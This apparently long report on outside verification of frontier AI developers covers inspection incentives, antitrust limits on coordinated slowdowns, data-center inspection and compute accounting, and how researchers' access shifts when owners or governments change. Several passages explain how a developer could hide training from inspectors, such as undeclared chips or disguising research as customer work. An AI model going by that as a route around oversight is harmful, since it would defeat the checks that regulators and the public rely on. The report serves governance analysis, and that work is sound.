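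Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. His more serious objection is that rivals copy Anthropic's pace as well as its precautions, which leaves the field worse off if the precautions are inadequate. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that its lead speeds up the whole field.

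A simple example shows why companies may need a push. Suppose an inspection costs a company $200 million in delay. It also benefits that company and its one rival by $150 million each, because it makes an accident that would turn customers against AI less likely. If only one company accepts inspection, $100 million of business moves to the other. The first company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is then:

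| | Rival accepts inspection | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts | +100 | −150 |
| Company refuses | +250 | 0 |

Two competing AI firms both do better if both grant access to outside verifiers than if both refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison for a slowdown in AI development.

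Reputation can change the result. If a company would lose more than $150 million in goodwill by being the only one to refuse inspection, it would accept once a rival had. Amodei's pledge was unconditional, so OpenAI in this example could have refused and taken the $250 million. It matched the pledge instead, which suggests it saw some disadvantage in being the one that refused, or some benefit of its own in being inspected.

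It's harder to tell whether the same pressure brought four companies into METR's Frontier Risk Report. Joining is safer when rivals are being examined too, and outsiders could see who took part, which gave companies a reason to match each other's participation. But because METR avoided comparing the companies, each gained little by matching or exceeding the depth of access the others gave.

When AI firms match each other's practices, standards rise if outsiders can see what the leader does and would notice a rival doing less. If outsiders can see only what firms announce, a rival can match the leader with a weaker version, as critics say OpenAI did with employee-like access. Matching can also lower standards when customers mostly notice who launches first. If one company releases a model after a week of testing and suffers no harm, its rivals will find it hard to justify a month of testing.

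### Why rivals can't simply agree

The companies could escape the dilemma if they all agreed to accept inspection, but they would need verifiers to check that everyone kept to the agreement. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that the leading companies would have to join and credibly prove that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

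American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can decide by itself to give evaluators four weeks before each launch, and its rivals can copy it. But if the companies agree to the four weeks together, they are agreeing to delay their products, which could violate the law.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over statements the companies' leaders had made six days earlier. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, the complaint cites a July statement by senior employees about the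 "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Public agreement with a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of an illegal deal, since courts generally require more than similar behavior. The suit is also about slowing development, not admitting evaluators. A shared rule on access would restrict competition much less, especially if it didn't delay launches. Still, a cautious lawyer might tell a company not to discuss a common testing period with its rivals.

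Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Altman was right about access, since each company could admit evaluators without consulting the others. A waiver would matter more for steps that require companies to agree, such as setting a common minimum time for testing.

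The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). A company could, for example, describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

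That case is a bad precedent for companies that want to agree on a slower pace because racing is dangerous, but it is less of a threat to joint work on how to test models. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Washington has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill. But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging." Officials have some reason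 to be suspicious, because an agreement to slow down would benefit the companies already ahead.

A law that gave verifiers the same minimum time at every frontier developer would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. If the delay pushed back the launch of the model in the earlier example by the full six weeks, it would cost about $577 million.

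Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been listed for only 11 days and its shares may have risen for other reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, although METR's staff inside the company might be able to. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's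 other research continues. The larger sacrifice may turn out to be moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work, which Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

If a six-week delay slowed Anthropic's progress so little, the company can presumably wait a few weeks for verifiers too. But this delay does little for verifiers directly, because it comes before there is a model to test. They could use the time to examine Anthropic's security and training plans, but Amodei said the company was waiting mainly to make its own improvements.

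Two other delays are more relevant. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing. The models already existed in both cases, so evaluators could have examined them without causing further delay.

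A company behind Anthropic might find such delays harder to withstand. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion, and METR had found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. A company that is already a few months behind and short of money could lose its remaining customers in six weeks. Anthropic isn't the only leading company to have paused, since OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. But neither company did so to give outsiders more time. Anthropic could show that it is willing to pause for that reason by promising its evaluators a minimum number of days with each new model before release.

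## Why is it harder to open a data center than a model?

Anthropic can give an evaluator an extra week with a new model without asking anyone, but it needs other companies' consent to let an inspector count all the chips it uses. It rents many of those chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which often sell time on their computers to many customers at once.

### What an inspector would look for

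*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes two tasks for an inspector. After a company declares, in confidence, which large groups of chips it has and what it uses them for, the inspector has to check that the declared work is real and follows the rules, and that the company has no undeclared chips or uses.

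Suppose a company has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has 100,000 chips, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips could reach the limit in:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Counting the chips therefore shows only that the company could break its promise within a month. The company could have used the same chips that month to answer customers' questions, so the inspector also needs evidence of what the chips were computing.

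| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most computing the site could do | What the chips have been doing |
| Power use | Whether the chips did more work than the company declared | What the extra work was |
| Network layout and traffic | Whether the chips are linked closely enough to train one large model, and whether the traffic fits the declared work | The content of encrypted traffic, unless the inspector has the key |
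| Code, data and saved results from training | Whether rerunning random parts gives the results the company claims | Work the company never declared |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Violations that only a few loyal employees know about |

Some of this evidence is much more sensitive than the rest. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of a company's chips is less useful to a rival than the weights, code and data the company runs on them. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellite images already show roughly how large a data center is, so a company might lose little by letting someone count the chips inside.

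Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate group of computers, which both sides help to secure, to check what the chips are computing without exposing the company's secrets. These computers would take in the company's data and output little more than a verdict. Chips that sign a statement of what they ran could also help, and UK AISI has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But relying on them throughout the industry might mean replacing chips that aren't secure enough, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

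Most of the technology for verifying how data centers are used isn't ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that nobody could yet verify rules on data center computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Perrigo (2026) described in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* a small group of engineers still working on the technology. For now, an operator could offer escorted visits, records and staff interviews, which are useful, though a company determined to cheat might get past them.

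An inspector who visits one data center learns little about the others. An evaluator who tests one model learns something useful about that model, whatever else the company has built. But if a company opens nine data centers to inspectors and trains a forbidden model in a tenth, the inspectors will miss the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because hidden data centers would be hard to find.

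### Who has to agree

Several companies can have rights in the same building. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the data center company Crusoe developed the buildings, and Oracle rents them, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI could promise an inspector a visit, but the inspector would probably also need permission from Oracle and the landlord.

The developer has the most to gain, because it made the promise that the inspection would confirm. But the inspection could also expose secrets about its training methods and reveal when its next model is likely to come out.

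The cloud company bears much of the cost of opening a data center to verifiers but gets little of the credit. Suppose a site's 100,000 chips rent for $3 an hour each. Closing the whole site for a day to install monitoring equipment would cost the company $7.2 million in revenue. Fitting sensors one rack at a time, with each rack off for two hours, would cost only $600,000. But the chips in a large training run work in step, so switching off one rack can halt the whole run, and the operator would want to wait for a gap between runs.

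A false alarm could cost far more than the installation. Baker and colleagues list temporarily pausing the chips involved as one possible response to ambiguous evidence. A week's pause at this site would cost about $50 million, even if the inspector then found nothing wrong.

The cloud company could also share the blame for a real violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report their customers' violations, so that a company that failed to report one would look complicit. A cloud company may not want to police its largest customer. But some of the equipment might help it sell computing. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* notes that the same technology could prove to customers that their answers come from the AI model they paid for.

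The landlord has less to lose, since it mainly supplies the building, power and cooling. It will care about who enters the building, what they might damage, and whether its tenant can keep paying the rent. Lenders also care about the tenant's ability to pay. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo Global Management (no relation to Apollo Research) and Blackstone joined the chipmaker Broadcom in a plan to raise about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). Investors on that scale might want a say over any inspection that could lead to the chips being switched off.

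A cloud data center's other customers gain almost nothing from an inspection. A hospital that keeps its records there has no stake in whether an AI company honors a training limit, but it would worry about an inspector's equipment reading its traffic. The AI company's own customers also want privacy, and some pay for an arrangement under which the company keeps no copy of their exchanges with the model. An inspector can't read those exchanges later to confirm that they were customer work, so a dishonest company could disguise research as work for these customers.

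The host government may object even if every company agrees. Foreign inspectors could be spies, and Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices might contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Harack and colleagues describe the problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive sites where possible. The White House was reluctant to let British testers see new American models first, and it would probably object much more strongly to foreign officials in an American server hall.

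In principle, the developer could pay the others to agree to an inspection. Say an inspection is worth $10 million to the developer and costs the cloud company $4 million, the landlord $1 million and the other customers $3 million. The developer could cover all $8 million and still gain $2 million. But if the cloud company demands $7 million, the total rises to $11 million and the deal fails. A developer opening a model usually has to weigh only its own gains and losses.

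Google would find it easier than most AI developers to open a data center to verifiers, because it also runs a cloud business and owns many of its data centers. It would still have to protect its cloud customers. Developers that rent data centers have the most bargaining power before they sign, when a cloud company hoping for an order worth billions might accept an inspection clause that it would refuse later.

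### How banks got into the cloud companies' buildings

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include inspection rights in some contracts with technology suppliers. If a firm relies on a supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier and copy key documents on site.

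These visits could easily become a nuisance. If 50 banks each inspected the same cloud company for a week, the company would have inspectors in the building almost all year. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, confirms that firms can pool their audits instead, especially when several depend on the same supplier. Contracts may also try to limit inspections. In September 2025, ESMA (2025), the EU's financial markets regulator, answered a question about whether a bank and its supplier could agree on a maximum, such as one audit a year.

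DORA also lets the bank and the supplier agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of other customers in the building. This is sensible, though a supplier could use it to offer a certificate when the bank would have preferred a visit.

Regulators now also supervise the largest suppliers directly. On November 18, 2025, the European authorities named the first "critical" suppliers. The list in ICTTF's *DORA* includes the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, and Equinix, which rents out space in data centers, so the law covers landlords too. IBM, which is also on the list, says in *One year into DORA application* that this is the first time financial regulators have supervised technology suppliers directly and continuously. If a critical supplier doesn't comply, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their contracts with it, according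 to the compliance software company SureCloud.

Cloud companies accept all this because they would lose their European financial customers if they refused. Every bank has to ask for the same rights, so a cloud company can't avoid inspection by choosing less demanding banks. The audits also put few secrets at risk, because they mostly concern security and reliability, which an auditor can judge without learning what any other customer is computing.

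AI developers could put similar clauses in their own cloud contracts, but a bank inspects its supplier to protect itself, while an inspector checking a training limit would be investigating the customer and using the cloud company as a source of evidence. The cloud company's bills could be useful because they show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. They don't show what the chips computed, but they would make it hard to hide a whole cluster. Producing the bills wouldn't interrupt anyone's work, and the developer could agree to disclose its own without involving other customers.

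### Inspection in return for chips

The United States has offered foreign data centers a more direct bargain. Exporters often need a license to send advanced AI chips abroad. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lets a data center apply for advance approval instead. Once approved, it can receive the covered chips without a separate license for each shipment.

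In return, the data center must accept on-site reviews by American officials, according to the trade publication WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*. BIS also expects extensive physical and digital security and regular reports, and it publishes the name and location of each approved site. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that officials consider the applicant's "technology roadmap," the kind of plan a company would normally hide from rivals.

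The host government must also give Washington assurances about how the data center will use the technology. A government that would otherwise turn away foreign inspectors has a reason to admit these ones, because it wants the chips. The operator, landlord and tenants have a reason too, since an empty building earns nothing. This solves much of the consent problem, because everyone with a veto gets something in return. BIS makes clear that a data center that stays out of the program or fails to qualify can still receive chips under ordinary licenses, so it mainly loses speed and certainty.

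It's unclear whether any operator has admitted inspectors under the program, though its terms look attractive. In January 2025, as part of a wider rule on chip exports, the Biden administration split the data center approvals into universal and national versions. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes an "intensive application process" for the national version, with several agencies reviewing each request. That May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the wider rule and would not enforce it. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* still included requirements for data center applications in late June 2026, but there appears to be no public report of an approved data center.

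The reward may not last either. Samsung and SK hynix held an older form of the status for their chip factories in China. It expired, and they now depend on annual licenses, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by the data center company Introl. The government could change the terms a year after an operator rebuilt its security to qualify.

| | Bank audits under DORA | Validated End User program | Voluntary access to models |
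|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Banks, their auditors and regulators | American officials | Evaluators the developer accepts |
| What they check | Security and reliability | Whether anyone misuses or diverts the chips | What a model can do and how the company manages its risks |
| What the company gets | European financial customers | Easier access to chips | Advice, reputation and perhaps lighter regulation |
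| What refusing costs | Those customers | The easier access | Often very little |

Both data center schemes give the operator a benefit it can measure in money, while the rewards for opening a model are vaguer. But neither scheme is meant to establish how much computation was used to train a particular model.

### What a promise to slow down would need

No frontier developer is publicly known to have let an outside verifier inspect a data center to check compliance with a limit on training. An inspection could have happened in secret, but a developer that wanted credit for it would have had a strong reason to announce it.

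Neither of the closest examples would necessarily reveal a second training run somewhere else. METR had to rely on Anthropic's own figures for training and computing power, and it is examining a large OpenAI training run for misbehavior by the model.

Until recently, verifiers also had little to check, because developers rarely promised to limit their training. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model until January is an exception. To confirm the delay independently, a verifier would have to rule out pretraining on every large group of chips the company owns or rents. METR's staff inside Anthropic could at least look for signs of pretraining in internal records, which would cost less, but Anthropic could deceive them more easily.

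A developer also has little reason to accept a data center inspection if it is slowing down alone. Its customers are unlikely to care how many operations went into a model, but its rivals would care a great deal, because they might agree to slow down if they could be sure that it had. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules. An inspection therefore benefits a developer much more if it gets its rivals to open their own data centers.

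Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every such promise would require auditors to know how many chips a company has and what it uses them for. This includes promises that don't mention computing, such as waiting before using a new model internally, because the company could break the promise on chips the auditors can't see. Lifland also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough, because if research continues during the delay, unused ideas pile up and may produce a sudden jump when training resumes. A better promise would limit the total computing used for AI research.

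*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report what it uses its computing for. The company would log every job its chips ran, including who started it and how long it took, and sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, after an auditor had checked them. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This would cost the company less than leaving the chips idle, because customers pay. Publishing percentages would also reveal less than publishing its total capacity.

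Sorting the jobs would cause arguments, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing in that group were really capability research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would also have to recognize that the project was capability research.

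Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company were trying hard to cheat. That may be good enough for a limit on the share of computing used for research, where a reported 20% might be 26%. It is much worse for a fixed limit on training. For a company with a million chips like those in the earlier example, a 6% error would allow 60,000 chips to go undeclared, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

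A complete ban on training might be easier to check than a limit, though a limit would let some training continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that under a ban, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were running permitted models for users.

Even the simpler check isn't ready to use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Verification tools would allow them to reopen, which gives cloud companies, landlords and lenders their own reason to pay for those tools. Closing the 100,000-chip site for six months would cost its owners about $1.3 billion in revenue. If they saw a 2% chance of such a treaty, their expected loss would be $26 million, far more than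 the $600,000 of downtime needed to fit the sensors. But the sensors would protect them only if the governments that signed the treaty trusted the equipment, and those governments have not yet agreed on a design.

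## What happens to access when owners, leaders or governments change?

Even if a developer, its cloud company and its landlord all agree to an inspection, the people who agreed may no longer be in charge when the inspector arrives. Much of verifiers' current access depends on a few executives, a short contract or a habit. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge of ongoing access, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists his reputation among the risks to its business. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lasts four months. British testers had come to expect Anthropic's new models before release, but no law stopped the company from bypassing them in September.

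A new owner also has less to lose by ending access. Suppose access costs a company 5 units a year more than it brings in. A chief executive who publicly promised access would lose 8 units' worth of reputation by ending it, so they keep it. A new owner who never made the promise might lose only 2, so they end it, even though neither the cost of access nor the safety of the models has changed.

### Twitter after the sale

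Twitter, now called X, used to let researchers download posts in bulk, which helped them study how false stories spread. Approved academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company told researchers that free access would end, according to Reuters in The Japan Times (2023).

The new $100 plan covered only 10,000 tweets a month. Nieman Lab reported that serious research required a plan that started at $42,000 a month, or about half a million dollars a year. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to technology companies' data, warned that the change would break more than 300 projects it knew of.

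That September the coalition surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. They had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies, and most feared that X would sue them over their work, as Dang reports. In a survey of 168 research groups summarized on snurb.info, about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. Many groups could also no longer maintain the tools and datasets they had built for the public. People who had lost their data had more reason to answer these surveys, so the percentages may be too high. But the number of damaged projects is probably too low, since it leaves out everyone who didn't reply.

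Musk said scammers running automated accounts were badly abusing free access, and that a fee and identity checks would stop them. This was a poor reason to cut off academics, whom Twitter had already vetted. Musk also objected to AI companies training their models on tweets without paying, and Twitter needed money. But few universities could afford the new prices, so charging them could not have raised much.

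The fear of being sued was reasonable. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

In June 2022, before its sale to Musk, Twitter signed an EU code of practice on disinformation, which included commitments to give researchers data. The code was voluntary, and Musk withdrew the company from it in May 2023.

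### CrowdTangle and the law it inspired

Meta closed CrowdTangle, its own research tool, without any change of owner. Facebook had bought the tool in 2016, and journalists and researchers used it to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the company broke up the team that ran it, and CrowdTangle's founder left later that year. Meta shut the tool down on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024).

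The coalition had surveyed users about the closure that May and received 36 responses from 34 organizations. Tech Policy Press, a coalition member, reports that 32 of them described an impact on their work. The sample is small, and the coalition opposed the closure. *Researchers fear effects of Meta's CrowdTangle shutdown* (Kroet, 2024) describes wider calls from researchers, journalists and civil society groups to keep the tool.

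Meta said it wanted to put its resources into a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards. The library includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many views a post had. But only academic institutions and nonprofits devoted to research could apply, according to The Washington Times (2024), so most commercial newsrooms could not get access. Critics said Meta closed CrowdTangle because what it showed was inconvenient, an explanation that Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* put in its headline. Both explanations could be true. Journalists had used CrowdTangle for years to show that inflammatory political posts were among the most popular on Facebook.

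The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Meta's CrowdTangle tool inspired that rule, according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*, and some people called the rule "the CrowdTangle provision." Meta closed the tool soon after lawmakers wrote the rule.

The law has restored only part of what researchers lost. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against Meta, partly over its plan to close CrowdTangle. Meta then added live CrowdTangle dashboards for that June's European elections, but shut them down with the rest of the tool in August. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for researchers were too burdensome.

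The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and X challenged the fine in court. The fine came nearly three years after Twitter announced the end of free access, which is as long as many research grants last. The law covers only research on risks within the EU, so someone studying an American election might not qualify. But it binds X whoever owns the company, and Musk couldn't withdraw from it as he had from the voluntary code.

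### Changes at three AI companies

AI companies have been through several such changes since 2023, but none has led to a documented loss of access as severe as the one at Twitter.

| Change | Outside access before | Outside access afterwards | What critics fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fires and rehires its chief executive, November 2023 | Up to six months of testing for GPT-4 | New agreements with government testers, but sometimes less than a week per model | Directors can't hold the chief executive to safety promises |
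| OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation, October 2025 | Tests of new models by METR, UK AISI and others | The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach, then embedded assessments | Investors' interests will win out |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Little public sign of deep testing | A testing agreement with CAISI; a promise to hire an outside auditor | Musk will cut off verifiers as he did Twitter's researchers |
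| Anthropic lists its shares, November 2026 | Six METR employees inside the company | No announced change in the first two weeks | Attention to the share price will discourage candor |

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, including Helen Toner. A few weeks before the firing, Altman had criticized her for a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

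The crisis gave outsiders good reason to doubt that OpenAI's board could enforce a promise of access against Altman's wishes. But verifiers kept testing the company's models afterwards, and in August 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the US government test them. Verifiers later got less time for testing, though competition with Google and others explains this at least as well as the change of directors.

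In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still appoints those directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these terms before they allowed the restructuring. The terms mainly settle who inside OpenAI makes safety decisions, so they don't help a verifier whom the company wants to keep out.

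*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. According to Fortune, these are the only three for-profit companies to have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Two decades later that board was suing Unilever over the sale of the brand's business in Israel. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion doesn't solve the underlying problem. Verifiers have had deeper access since the conversion, but the breach at Hugging Face is a much more likely cause than the conversion.

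In autumn 2026, OpenAI lost some of the people who dealt with verifiers. In the week of the White House accord, it fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. It's unclear what they allegedly shared or with whom, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair.

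Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, points out that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who report to private third parties. An employee who helps a verifier therefore depends on the company's permission, which a new manager could withdraw. The firings didn't end METR's relationship with OpenAI. The two announced new assessments about six weeks later.

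Musk remained in control of xAI after SpaceX bought it. On paper, outside access has increased since the sale, through the CAISI agreement and the White House accord. SpaceX earns billions from government contracts, so it has more reason than most AI companies to please the US government. The fear that Musk will shut verifiers out rests on what he did at Twitter, which is a reasonable basis, but xAI had much less access to take away than Twitter did.

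### What Anthropic has told its shareholders

A listed company's shareholders can normally replace its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published before the listing, describes a share structure that prevents public investors from doing so. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds another special share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

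The founders' share lapses if the number of founders remaining, out of seven, stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). So five founders would have to leave before public investors gained control of general votes, and even then the trust would choose most directors. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders, so a serious quarrel could give investors a say much sooner.

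The trust is the part of this structure most likely to defend outside access after the founders have gone. But Anthropic gives it no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It acts mainly by choosing directors, and it has been slow to do so. In early October it was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty, and Amodei could break a tie, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a global health charity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

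The trust may also have the direct power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, as *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, states. If that is right, the trustees could insist on at least some outside checking even after a new chief executive had lost interest in it.

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see exactly what it would take to dissolve the trust.

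None of the special shares gives verifiers a right of access. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could conclude in good faith that this purpose requires giving METR access, or that METR's reports should stop because they help less careful rivals.

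Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators but carry out the rest of Amodei's September proposals only if the whole industry does. The company would find it harder to drop its evaluators quietly after telling investors about them, partly because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But a plan in a prospectus is not a contract with METR. The filing was also an imperfect guide to what Anthropic would do, since a month later the company delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals.

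So far there is no sign that Anthropic's stock market listing has reduced access. Two weeks after going public, the company refused the British Parliament's request for METR's unredacted report, but it had made the redactions before the listing. It's much too early to tell what the company would do if a critical report caused its shares to fall sharply.

### New governments and their testers

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In June, less than a year after the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said companies would no longer have to put up with regulation disguised as national security.

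Lutnick gave CAISI a narrower job. It would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, study AI from rival countries, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. It would also be the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing.

The agreements survived all this. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The agency had kept working under its new name, and the companies still wanted its expertise and the government's goodwill. Britain's institute also went on testing models after "Safety" in its name became "Security" in February 2025.

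In June 2026 the new administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public can expect to learn less from this access. Companies may find it easier to admit a verifier that keeps its findings secret, so continued access under a new government is a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

### When a company tries to buy its assessor

Verifiers can also change owners. As OpenAI's staff tried to understand the security breaches of summer 2026, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks concerned a possible purchase or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that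 Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). Goodfire refused to sell. It has also received money from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

If the sale of Goodfire to OpenAI had gone through, OpenAI would have gained valuable tools, but Goodfire could no longer have assessed its models as an outsider. Other companies that had shown Goodfire their models would have had to trust its staff not to share their secrets with OpenAI.

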